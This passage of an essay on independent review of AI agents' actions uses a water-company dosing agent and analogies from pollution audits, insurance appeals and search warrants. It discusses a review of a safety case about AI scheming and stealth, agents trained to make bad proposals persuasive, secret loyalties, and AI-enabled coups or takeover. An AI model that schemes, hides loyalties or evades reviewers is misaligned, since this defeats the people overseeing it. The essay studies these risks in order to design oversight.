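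*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review by six people from outside the company, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind beyond a clarification at the start and its chance to comment on a draft. DeepMind had argued that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm, because ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from doing so. The reviewers concluded that this need had not been established. They found counterexamples in the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and the Knight Capital failure of 2012, in which faulty trading software sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes and caused losses of more than $460 million. In each case the harm came from a single bad change that an organisation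 had accepted, so nobody needed to hide anything.

The reviewers defined severe harm as a loss of more than $1 billion or at least 100 deaths. Knight Capital's loss was below that, so it is the weaker counterexample. Both events were accidents, so neither directly shows that a hostile AI could pass the same checks. But the CrowdStrike incident alone is enough to challenge the premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. It also closely resembles an agent's high-stakes action, in which one approved change can do damage within minutes.

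From public information, the reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on the model's release, what it counted as severe harm, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google. The answers to some of these questions may be in documents that DeepMind did not publish. An outsider with a fresh outlook but no access to such documents can therefore find a weak premise without knowing how much it matters.

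### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers rely on what employees, whose jobs depend on the company, are willing to tell them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

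The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public record does not settle which account is right. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, but it may also use a rule about secrets to punish an unwelcome disclosure. Colleagues can't easily tell which has happened, so the dismissals may make them more cautious whichever account is true. A reviewer employed by the developer faces this uncertainty in a way that one employed by a separate body does not. The Boeing survey measured the same fear of being punished among people whose formal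 duty was to act for the regulator.

### Secrets and speed

Developers have legitimate reasons for keeping some information private. Anthropic points out that details of its safety work could help malicious actors or reveal commercially sensitive facts about its computing power and training. Its solution is to show the evidence to evaluators and let them publish reasoned conclusions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) followed an early version of this approach, and METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts. A reviewer who has seen both can at least judge whether the redacted parts would change a reader's mind.

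Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that the study of how AI might escape human control is too immature for this kind of trust. Accountants can verify a company's books because they have settled standards, whereas researchers still disagree about how to measure whether a model would undermine its overseers. On this view, the evidence has to be public so that others can argue about it and develop standards. This argument is strong for claims that affect everyone, but weaker for a single action. The chemist can refuse a dose without publishing anything, and can see every relevant reading under a confidentiality agreement. Secrecy is therefore a weak reason to keep evidence from the person who approves the action.

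Speed is a better objection. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic amounted to roughly 28 weeks of work for one person, and the DeepMind review to about four months, while the water company needs an answer tonight. But most of the slow work is about the agent rather than the dose. Before the company starts using the agent, and again after each major update, outsiders can study how it fails and turn their findings into planted cases and a list of readings that must appear on the screen. A chemist who has learned from that work can then review a dose in 20 minutes.

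Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only a finished model come too late, because some dangerous behaviour arises during development and many risks depend on the company's procedures. Apollo was seeking this kind of work, so it had an interest in the conclusion. The argument still holds for the water company, because testing the dosing agent on the vendor's computers would not reveal that its sensors drift at the treatment works.

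### Evidence from the developer, decision by someone else

One objection is that the developer knows the system best. This is true, and it is why the insider has the higher c in the blind-spot calculation. A common reply is that the developer should give evidence but not decide. The vendor's engineer would explain how the agent reached its proposed dose, list the agent's known weaknesses and answer questions, and the chemist would approve or refuse the dose.

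Taking a decision away from the developer does little good if the developer still selects the evidence, as happened with the 737 MAX. The FAA had not delegated the decision on how much training pilots needed for the new aircraft. Its own staff made it using evidence from Boeing, and two Boeing pilots corrupted the decision by deceiving the staff about MCAS.

The division of roles therefore works only if the reviewer can get facts from elsewhere. The water company should own some of its sensors and send their readings straight to the chemist's screen. Its contract should oblige the vendor to disclose unfavourable test results without being asked. The chemist should also work out which dangers to check for before hearing the engineer's explanation. The DeepMind reviewers similarly recommend that outsiders do their own analysis of how a system could cause harm, then compare it with the developer's.

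The engineer should still have a part in the decision. The reasons for distrusting a developer's approval mostly don't apply to its refusals, because a vendor who says its own product is about to do something dangerous is speaking against its commercial interest. The company can let the engineer stop an action but not approve one alone. With the illustrative figures above, and if each acts on every danger they recognise, the engineer and an outside chemist would together stop 7.0 to 7.5 of the 10 harmful proposals, compared with 5.4 for the chemist alone. They would also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly refuses 5% of sound proposals, and their mistakes are unrelated, the company loses about 48 good changes a year instead of about 24. That is probably acceptable for a change in the disinfectant, which the agent can propose again the next day with better evidence.

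## Independence from the person or body making the request

The chemist in the water company's operations department judges doses well and has no tie to the vendor. But the operations manager, who asked for the saving, also writes the chemist's appraisal. If tonight's proposed dose looks too low for the river, the chemist can't refuse it without telling the boss that part of this year's savings target is out of reach.

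The manager, who made the request, would be an even worse reviewer. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich observed that people tend to ask whether they can believe a claim they like, but whether they must believe one they dislike. A manager who badly wants to cut spending will probably conclude that the evidence allows it. A consultant the manager hires as a reviewer has no stake in the saving but would like another contract. All of these reviewers also tend to hear only one side, because the manager can explain what the change would save and nobody represents the 200,000 customers.

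### Recognising a danger and approving it anyway

Let a be the chance that a reviewer approves a harmful proposal after recognising the harm in it. Then

stop rate = catch rate × (1 − a).

Suppose the operations chemist recognises 8 of the year's 10 harmful proposals but, under pressure, approves 4 of those 8. The stop rate is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and 6 harmful changes reach the pumps, 2 that the chemist missed and 4 that the chemist knowingly approved.

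More training can't solve this, because however skilled the reviewer becomes, the stop rate never rises above 1 − a. Some illustrative figures:

| Reviewer | Catch rate | a | Harmful changes let through (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations chemist | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| Faultless expert under the same manager | 1.0 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Less skilled chemist outside the manager's control | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
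| Equally skilled chemist outside the manager's control | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| Night clerk | 0.1 | 0 | 9.0 |

A faultless expert whom a manager can punish can let through more harm than a mediocre chemist whom the manager can't punish. An unskilled clerk can do worse than both, even under no pressure, so reviewers need both skill and independence.

In practice a probably varies from one proposal to the next. Reviewers give way more easily on a dose that might be harmless than on one that would certainly make people ill. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 is a reason to doubt that a falls to almost nothing when lives are clearly at stake. Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets under contract to NASA, had to confirm that they were fit to fly. On the evening before the launch, its engineers advised against flying because they feared that the rubber seals in the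 boosters would fail in the cold. NASA managers challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers conferred in private and reversed it, and seven astronauts died the next morning. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position "to accommodate a major customer".

The sociologist Diane Vaughan later disputed that reading. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argued that managers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights and gradually come to regard the damage as normal. On her account, they did not knowingly approve a disaster, and part of what looks like a high value of *a* was really a low catch rate. The two are hard to separate even in the best-documented cases, because people under pressure also learn not to see the problem.

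### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best causal evidence on independence comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Each audit team needed degrees in engineering, chemistry and biology, and the regulator recertified it every two years. An audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, the kind of rotation Laux recommends. A firm could lose its certificate for filing a false report.

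But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants paid about 24,000 on average for an audit, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try a different arrangement. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half for a treatment with four parts:

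- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

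Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also re-measured emissions at a sample of the plants that had kept the old system. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors at those plants had reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings lay just below the limit. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal under the old system and about 5% under the new one.

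The study's averages also give a rough estimate of something close to a stop rate. Auditors reported about 35% as many violations as the colleges found under the old system, and about 86% as many under the new one. The difference isn't purely a matter of a, because an auditor who never takes a reading has not recognised any violation. Being paid by the plants led auditors to skip readings as well as to hide violations, so pressure from the requester can lower the catch rate too.

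Skill cannot explain the change, because some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported more violations at the plants that had not chosen them. The result also suggests, encouragingly, that better incentives can reduce auditors' bias. The psychologist Max Bazerman and colleagues had argued that auditors who are deeply involved with a client find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial, but if that were the whole explanation, new incentives would have changed little.

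The new system also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, pollution at the plants in the new system was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the reduction came from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator penalized most harshly. The estimate depends partly on a few extreme readings, and capping them reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

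The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from independence. The researchers expected the parts to depend on one another. A plant could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody re-checked the readings, and an auditor known for leniency would still win business if plants could choose their auditors. The pollution levels that auditors reported also jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, although the researchers did not randomise its timing. The experiment is therefore evidence for independence combined with verification, in a setting where cheating was already common.

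The water company could copy most of the package. It could keep a small group of qualified chemists outside the manager's control, assign each proposal to one of them at random, and pay them the same whatever they decide. A second chemist could re-check a random fifth of the decisions. With 500 proposals a year and 20 minutes per check, this would add about 33 hours of work a year.

India has since adopted part of the design nationally. In August 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued rules that require environmental auditors to be assigned at random and exclude anyone with family or financial ties to the project. The rules leave the payment of audit fees to guidelines, so a central fund is possible but not guaranteed.

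### Doctors who work for the insurer

US health insurance has explicit rules about who may review an insurer's decision not to pay for a treatment. The insurer is in much the same position as the requester, since it proposes the denial and saves money if the denial stands. The harmful action is a wrongful denial, which the reviewer approves by upholding it.

US federal regulations require that an appeal inside an employer's health plan be decided afresh, without deference to the first decision. The person who decides the appeal must be neither the person who made the first decision nor that person's subordinate. If the case depends on medical judgement, they must consult a clinician trained in the relevant field who is new to the case and not a subordinate of anyone consulted before.

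The rule requires only limited independence, because a colleague in the same office satisfies it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) also forbids insurers to base hiring, pay, promotion or dismissal on how likely someone is to support a denial. This addresses the right problem, but employees can usually guess what their employer wants even when their pay and jobs don't depend on it.

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, had been rejecting claims in batches without opening the patients' files. According to its investigation, a computer system flagged the claims because the treatment did not match a list of approved diagnoses. Internal documents showed that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

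Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system was simple sorting software that did not use AI and covered common, fairly cheap procedures. It also said that nobody went without care because of the system, since the review took place after treatment. But a patient whose claim is denied after treatment still receives the bill.

Patients sued in federal court in California in 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true. California has passed a law on the use of AI in such decisions.

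If the reports are accurate, the doctors were qualified but had no time to review the claims properly. The case does not show how much their employer's interest contributed, because even an independent doctor could not review a medical claim in 1.2 seconds. But the employer set the pace and gained from the denials. An independent reviewer would have had less reason to accept that pace.

### Taking the dispute outside

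A patient who loses an internal appeal to a health insurer can often ask for an external review by clinicians who don't work for the insurer. Under the minimum standards for state systems in the Code of Federal Regulations, the insurer must pay for the review and accept the decision, but can't choose the reviewer. The reviewer can't have a significant professional, family or financial conflict of interest involving the insurer, the patient, the doctor who recommended the treatment or the manufacturer of the drug. For an AI agent, the equivalent is a reviewer who is independent of both the developer and the requester.

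Some insurers instead fall under a federal system, in which the insurer contracts with at least three review organisations and assigns cases among them by rotation or another unbiased method, such as random selection. This stops the insurer from picking a lenient reviewer for a particular case, but the insurer still chooses the organisations. The Gujarat plants' habit of shopping for auditors suggests that leaving this choice to the insurer is a real weakness.

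The federal system also has a provision worth copying, which lets the reviewer reverse a denial solely because the insurer failed to hand over its documents in time. The equivalent at the water company would be to reject a proposal automatically when the river readings are missing. A requester who wants approval then has a reason to supply the evidence, including any that weakens the case for the proposal.

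External reviewers in New York overturned insurers' denials in 46.7% of 51,394 cases between May 2019 and December 2025, according to MHANYS's *Huge rates of insurance denials get overturned by independent review experts*. Healthcare Dive reports that the share rose from 38% in 2019 to almost 53% in 2025, and ranged from about 36% for one insurer to 85% for another.

So few cases reach an outside reviewer that the figures can't show that insurers' own reviewers get nearly half of their cases wrong. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers selling plans on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance website, denied about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of these denials to the insurer, or about 0.3%, and the insurers upheld 66% of those appealed. At least 5,881 cases went on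 to external review, or about one denial in 14,500. Many of the other denials were administrative and would not have qualified for external review, but the cases that reached it are still a tiny and unusual sample.

How often outside reviewers reverse an insurer's denials depends heavily on which patients appeal. Suppose an insurer makes 1,000 denials, 50 of them wrong, and the reviewers never make a mistake. If half of the wrongly denied patients appeal but only 1% of the others do, the reviewers will see 25 wrong denials and about 10 right ones, and will reverse about 72%. If everyone appeals, they will reverse 5%, even though the insurer's decisions are just as good.

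The share of denials that reviewers overturn varies widely with the kind of case. In California's system for injured workers, outside reviewers issued 152,351 decisions in 2025 and overturned more than one in ten denials, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Becker's *Health plans losing nearly half of cases that reach independent medical review* reports that, for ordinary health plans, reviewers overturned most denials in California but upheld more than two thirds in Washington. Those figures come from a study of four states by Grace Lin and colleagues (UCSF, *Insurance Appeals*). Even among genetic tests for cancer, reversal rates ranged from 7.3% for melanoma to 54.8% for ovarian cancer.

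A reversal also doesn't prove that the insurer was wrong on the evidence it had. The New York researchers assumed the insurer was wrong, but ACDIS's *Insurance denials overturned at high rates by independent review experts, analysis says* quotes their caution that patients may have supplied more information before the reversal. Getting more information is a benefit of the system, because the reviewer hears from the patient and the patient's doctor as well as the insurer.

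The New York figures still provide some evidence that independence matters. The insurer had generally already rejected an appeal in these cases, and qualified outside reviewers looking at the same patients disagreed with the insurer almost half the time. A better test would take a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed, and give identical files to an inside and an outside reviewer. The re-checks in Gujarat did roughly this for factory emissions.

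### Orders that people can refuse

In a company or a government, carrying out one person's request normally takes many people. An accountant has to make the entry, and a soldier has to load the truck. Each of them could refuse the request, report it to someone else or delay it. An obedient AI agent that does all of this work removes those opportunities.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply this argument to the seizure of state power in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). They point out that even dictators have needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that those people have sometimes refused. If AI systems become able to replace these people, a small group that controls the systems might no longer need anyone else's consent. They warn of threats such as leaders openly deploying AI systems loyal to them and developers building in secret loyalties. Their proposed remedies include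 rules against AI systems assisting a coup and audits for hidden loyalties.

In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag out the lawmakers inside and that he had not carried out the order. Yoon denied giving it. The lawmakers stayed and, within hours of the declaration, voted to end martial law.

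If an unlawful plan needs n people, and each refuses with probability r independently of the others, the chance that all of them cooperate is (1 − r)^n. With 100 people who each have only a 5% chance of refusing, that chance is about 0.6%. If AI agents do the work and one such person approves it, the chance is 95%. Three independent reviewers who each refuse 80% of unlawful orders, and any of whom can block one, would lower it to 0.2^3, or 0.8%. A few independent reviewers could therefore, in principle, protect against unlawful plans about as well as a large workforce whose members each have a small chance of refusing.

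Real refusals are not independent of one another. People are afraid at the same time and for the same reasons, so the crowd is a less reliable check than the formula implies. In Stanley Milgram's experiment, published in 1963, 26 of 40 volunteers obeyed an experimenter's instructions to give a stranger what they thought were electric shocks, up to the highest level on the machine. It is also easier for a leader to replace three reviewers than to replace an army. When President Richard Nixon wanted to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him in 1973, his attorney general and then the deputy refused and left office, and the next official in line carried out the order. The refusals helped turn the public against Nixon but did not stop the dismissal, because he could keep asking until somebody agreed.

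Critics can also object that officials who refuse orders may be obstructing a government that voters chose. This is a serious problem if reviewers can refuse whatever they dislike, but a smaller one if they may refuse only for stated reasons, such as illegality or danger to others, and the requester can appeal to a court or another independent body.

Another objection is that the agent itself could refuse. Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026), which describes how the company's models should behave, asks Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, much as soldiers and officials have done. An agent that reliably did so would be valuable, and it would have no livelihood to protect. But the public would have to trust the developer's training and its judgement of what is illegitimate, and a secret loyalty in the agent would defeat the safeguard. An agent that overrules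 people also raises the worry about AI systems that people can't correct. With a human reviewer, the agent can remain obedient while someone other than the requester can still refuse.

A reply in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on LessWrong, an online forum, argues that people attempting such a coup would make it easier for a disloyal AI to take power. They would have to trust the AI and could not easily use other humans to keep it under control. The reply therefore disputes the view, held by some people, that a human seizure of power is at least an alternative to one by AI systems. The argument is speculative, but it suggests that removing human checks on the requester may also remove checks on the AI.

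Most agents will never receive an order of this kind, but the same mechanism applies to smaller requests. A manager who wants to backdate an invoice currently needs a bookkeeper to go along with it, but a manager using an agent would need only permission to approve the agent's action.

### When users approve their own agents

A programmer who tells an agent to tidy a folder and then approves each deletion is both requester and reviewer. Requiring an independent reviewer in every case would forbid this, and people would need someone else's approval to delete their own photos.

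Requiring an independent reviewer when a programmer's command risks only the programmer's own files would be absurd, because independence is meant to protect people who bear a loss they did not choose. The programmer may still be careless or misunderstand the command. A backup or a clearer screen would help with that, but a second reviewer with no stake in the files would add little.

One workable test for whether users may approve an agent's action is whether they could take the same action themselves without anyone else's approval. People may spend their own savings on an unwise holiday, so they may approve an agent's booking for one. An employee who needs a second signature to pay a supplier £50,000 should also need one when an agent prepares the payment.

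The test is hard to apply in some cases. Files on a work laptop may belong to the employer, and a "personal" folder may synchronise with a colleague's. A programmer's experimental code affects nobody else until the agent installs it on a server that customers use. In the gym incident, the user asked only for a booking, but a stranger on the waiting list was harmed. A company therefore needs to classify actions by whom they can affect, and it can't rely on the user's description of the task. When the agent can't tell who owns a file, it should treat the file as someone else's.

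An action that needs no review when one person does it by hand may need review when an agent repeats it thousands of times. For example, a person may write to a neighbour without permission, but an agent can write to 100,000 people in an afternoon.

Messages are a common case in which users may not notice harm to other people. In the experiment on private information, one draft disclosed another job candidate's traumatic experience. The user had no personal reason to fear that disclosure and might well like the draft because it was warm and detailed. Requiring an outside reviewer for every email would be excessive, so it is probably sensible to let users approve ordinary messages and reserve independent review for disclosures that could do serious damage, such as sending out a company's medical records.

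### "Only the requester knows what was meant"

Instructions to AI agents leave a lot unsaid. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2026) discusses a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. He asks whether the agent may use any website it likes, which limits are implicit in the instruction, when the agent should come back for consent, and who should be liable for harm. An outside reviewer can't know whether this user would accept a high risk of losing the money. If an outsider reviews the agent's actions instead of the requester, they could therefore approve actions that are harmless to others but not what the requester wanted.

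This is a good reason to ask the requester, but not to ask only the requester. An action can match the instruction and still endanger somebody else. The user in Kolt's example can say how much of the $100,000 to risk, but can't give permission on behalf of the customers whom a misleading advertisement would cheat. At the water company, the operations manager really did mean to lower the dose, but doing so may still be dangerous.

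For actions that can seriously harm others, both the manager and a chemist outside the manager's control should have to agree. The manager confirms that the proposal is what the company wanted, and the chemist decides whether it is safe. Police officers and magistrates divide the work in a similar way when officers apply for a search warrant.

The chemist also needs to know what the manager meant, at least to notice when the agent has gone beyond it. The manager can write down the instruction, including any limits, before the agent starts. The screen can then show it next to the proposal and the agent's earlier steps, as the better screens did in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. If the instruction is unclear, the chemist can ask the manager about it in writing, since a conversation in the manager's office would provide the same facts but put considerable pressure on the chemist.

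The manager will sometimes be right to think that the chemist is wrong, so there should be a way to challenge a refusal. The manager can submit new evidence to the same chemist, or appeal to a panel of chemists that the manager did not choose and that sees the reasons for the first refusal. The pumps stay at their current setting until the panel decides. The manager should not be able to take the same proposal to another chemist in the hope of a different answer, as the Gujarat plants could with their auditors.

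## Search warrants and research ethics boards: two systems that demand both

A police officer who wants to search a house is in much the same position as a manager who wants an AI agent to cut a chlorine dose. Both want approval, and the people a mistake would harm don't know about the request. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution usually requires the officer to first convince someone else to issue a warrant. That person may do so only if there is "probable cause", roughly enough evidence for a reasonable person to believe that a crime has taken place and that the search will find evidence of it.

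### The clerks of Tampa

The closest existing statement that a reviewer must be both independent and competent comes from case law on who may issue a warrant. In *Shadwick v. City of Tampa* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the issuer must be "neutral and detached" and "capable of determining whether probable cause exists".

The case concerned a man arrested for impaired driving in Tampa, Florida. The U.S. Supreme Court heard at oral argument that the offence carried up to six months in jail. A clerk of the city's court had issued the arrest warrant. Such clerks collected traffic fines and kept the court's records, and needed no legal training. The man argued that only a judicial officer could issue a warrant, but the justices unanimously ruled that the clerks could issue this kind.

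Independence was the easier question, because the clerks worked for the city court's judge and nobody had shown any link to the police or prosecutors. The clerks had no fixed term of office, but the justices declined to hold them to a higher standard than judges, many of whom have to seek re-election or reappointment.

The justices found the clerks competent because the clerks had narrow powers. They could issue arrest warrants for breaches of city ordinances, such as drunkenness or trespass, but not search warrants or arrest warrants for crimes under state law. The justices presumed that a clerk could read a sworn statement and tell whether there was good reason to think somebody had driven drunk, since juries decide harder questions. They also said that an overworked judge might handle an application more hastily than a clerk.

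The water company could apply the same reasoning to its AI agent by letting the night clerk approve orders for cleaning supplies and leaving dosing changes to a chemist. But the justices presumed the clerks' competence without asking for a test of it, which is too trusting when a mistake could do grave harm. They also paid more attention to how hard the judgement was than to how much harm a mistake would do. If the agent asked to delete the only copy of the customer records, a clerk could easily see that this was wrong, but approving it by mistake would still do severe harm.

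The ruling did not decide whether the clerk had used the power well in this case. Tampa's charter, which the justices quoted, provided that once an officer swore a statement, the judge or clerk "shall issue a warrant". Read literally, this wording gave the clerk no power to refuse, but the justices did not discuss it.

### An investigator and a five-dollar fee

A year earlier, the U.S. Supreme Court had ruled on a warrant issued by someone who certainly knew the law. In *Coolidge v. New Hampshire* (1971), the state's attorney general was leading a murder investigation and was going to prosecute the case. The attorney general also had the powers of a justice of the peace, and used them to sign the warrant to search the suspect's car. The state argued that any magistrate would have issued the warrant on the same evidence (UNC School of Government, 2011). The Court still held the warrant invalid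 because the attorney general was not neutral.

The state may have been right about other magistrates, just as a manager who approves a lower dose may be right about the chemistry. But it is very hard to establish afterwards whether an approver's stake in the matter changed the decision. A flat rule against approvals by anyone with a stake removes the need to establish this.

In *Connally v. Georgia* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a system in which Georgia's justices of the peace had no salary. They earned $5 for each warrant they issued and nothing for one they refused. Georgia's highest court had thought the fee too small to matter, but the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. A justice of the peace with 20 applications in a week would earn $100 by approving them all and $80 by refusing four. A single $5 fee is unlikely to change a decision, but the fee always favours approval. A firm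 that supplied reviewers for AI agents and charged for each approved action would have the same incentive.

### Three minutes in Utah

These rulings settle who may issue a warrant but not how carefully that person must read applications. The best evidence on how carefully judges read them comes from Utah. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analysed 33,465 applications that police filed electronically there between March 2017 and January 2020. The state's system recorded, to the second, when a judge opened and decided each application.

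Judges eventually approved 98% of the applications that officers did not withdraw, and over 93% at the first submission. With withdrawn applications included, the shares are about 97% and 90%. Half of all reviews took about three minutes or less, and judges approved one warrant in ten within 60 seconds.

| Decision | 10% took no longer than | 25% took no longer than | Half took no longer than | 75% took no longer than |
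|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 0:57 | 1:37 | 2:50 | 5:13 |
| Refused | 2:33 | 4:15 | 6:54 | 11:58 |

(Times are in minutes and seconds.)

Refusals took more than twice as long as approvals. If judges were looking for a missing element, refusals should be faster, because a judge could stop reading on finding one. The researchers therefore infer that judges start out expecting to approve. The software may also contribute. A judge approves a warrant by clicking a green thumbs-up but has to give a reason to refuse one, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *New data show Utah judges are often spending less than three minutes*, so some of the extra time may be typing. Refusing takes more work than approving, which is the kind of friction that Sterz and colleagues warned about. Some groups in Utah have proposed that judges should also explain in writing why they approved a warrant (The Salt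 Lake Tribune, 2019). That would even out the effort, though judges might soon reuse a stock sentence.

Judges spent hardly any more time on longer applications. The correlation between an application's length and the time a judge spent approving it was close to zero (0.069), and it was no higher when the researchers counted only the words that described the facts. After they adjusted for the judge, the district and other factors, each additional 600 words added about a minute, a rate more than twice the average adult reading speed of 238 words a minute.

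The median approved application was 979 words long, and the median factual section was 465. At average reading speed, those facts would take about two minutes to read, leaving less than a minute of the median approval time to think about them and issue the warrant. Judges probably read legal documents faster than most people and know which passages they can skip. But the recorded times are upper limits, because the clock kept running if a judge opened an application and then answered the phone. The researchers conclude that judges skimmed at least half of the approved applications or did not read them in full. In UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, de Figueiredo calls this "a perfunctory reading" but stresses that the study is not an attack on judges.

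### What the approved warrants contained

Fast reviews would matter less if the approved applications were all sound, so de Figueiredo and colleagues read a random sample of 231 approved warrants. As they expected, most were justified, but several rested on very thin evidence. In one, police had found a stolen gun under a passenger's seat and asked for DNA from two people in the car, without explaining what the DNA would show. Many more had smaller faults, such as a missing address or text that was hard to understand.

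The researchers then read 40 of the warrants that judges had approved within a minute, leaving out drink-driving cases and resubmissions. One application contained nearly 2,700 words of dense facts to justify entering a home at night without knocking, and a judge approved it in 46 seconds. Reading all of it in that time would require a speed of about 3,500 words a minute.

Another judge took 39 seconds to approve a warrant for "[a] rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector". The officer had filled in the form wrongly, and the judge had apparently let the software copy the entries across, so the warrant did not identify the phone's owner. On its face, it allowed the police to seize any phone that fitted the description. The mistake was probably harmless, but it was obvious to anyone who read the page.

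The sample is not enough to estimate how often judges approve bad applications. The researchers judged probable cause themselves, a question on which lawyers often disagree, and they describe examples without giving an error rate. They also could not read the refused applications, because the state does not keep them. An organisation that wants to learn from its reviewers' decisions should therefore keep refused proposals as well as approved ones.

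### The courts' reply

Court officials gave The Salt Lake Tribune several innocent explanations for fast approvals. A judge who has already refused an application needs little time to check the corrected version. An officer who wants several warrants in one investigation may repeat the same facts in each. Judges also told the researchers that drink-driving applications are nearly identical, and they are urgent because the suspect's blood alcohol is falling.

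All of this is reasonable, but it accounts for little of the speed. Without drink-driving cases, the median approval time rose from 2:50 to 3:11. The main results also held when the researchers left out resubmissions and near-copies of earlier applications.

The Utah Judiciary rejects the study's conclusions. It says in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026) that it pointed out errors in the data and problems with the method almost a year before publication, and that the researchers did not make the corrections it suggested. The judiciary's own data give an average of about 12 minutes per warrant, while the study's average is about nine minutes after the researchers removed 17 extreme cases. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because an average of 12 minutes is compatible with half of the reviews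 taking three minutes or less. A few hour-long reviews raise the average a lot but barely move the median.

Utah's court administrator also pointed out that a defendant can later ask the trial court to throw out evidence from a bad search. This rarely happens. One judge, James Blanch, had seen two such challenges in six years, and others had seen none. In an older study of 7,500 criminal cases in three other states, courts excluded physical evidence in only 0.69%. This later check helps innocent people least, because those whose homes the police search without finding anything may never appear in court.

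### Strict judges and weak applications

A 98% approval rate is as ambiguous as any high approval rate, and warrants add a further complication because police officers learn what a judge will accept. An officer who knows that the judge reads carefully will not write up a hunch. A strict judge may therefore refuse very few applications because officers do not submit the weak ones.

Suppose two districts each have one judge, and officers in each district have 80 sound reasons for a search and 20 weak ones. Both judges approve every sound application. One judge refuses 80% of weak applications, so officers submit only 2 of them. The other refuses 10%, so officers submit all 20.

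| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Applications submitted | 82 | 100 |
| Weak applications refused | 1.6 | 2 |
| Approval rate | 98% | 98% |
| Weak searches that go ahead | 0.4 | 18 |

Most of the strict judge's benefit never appears in the court's records. An AI agent may also learn what its reviewers refuse, if its developer trains it on their decisions. It could learn to make better proposals, or learn to describe bad ones more persuasively, as the models trained by Wen and colleagues did.

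Comparing judges with one another is more informative than the overall approval rate. In Utah, judges take turns on call, so those in the same district should see similar applications. Yet some approved nearly all of them while colleagues approved less than 80%. If the applications really were similar, some judges must have made many mistakes, either by approving weak applications or by refusing sound ones. Part of the spread is chance, because the comparison includes judges with only a few dozen decisions. But police officers told the researchers that they sometimes held an application back until a more favourable judge came on duty. If they held back the weak ones, the lenient judges approved a worse set of applications, and the real difference between judges is larger than the measured one.

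Máximo Langer, who reviewed the study for the legal journal Jotwell, accepts that nobody knows the right approval rate or reading time but still finds the researchers' concerns persuasive. He seems right, given the 46-second approval of a long document and the errors that a careful reader would have noticed.

### Independent, qualified and in a hurry

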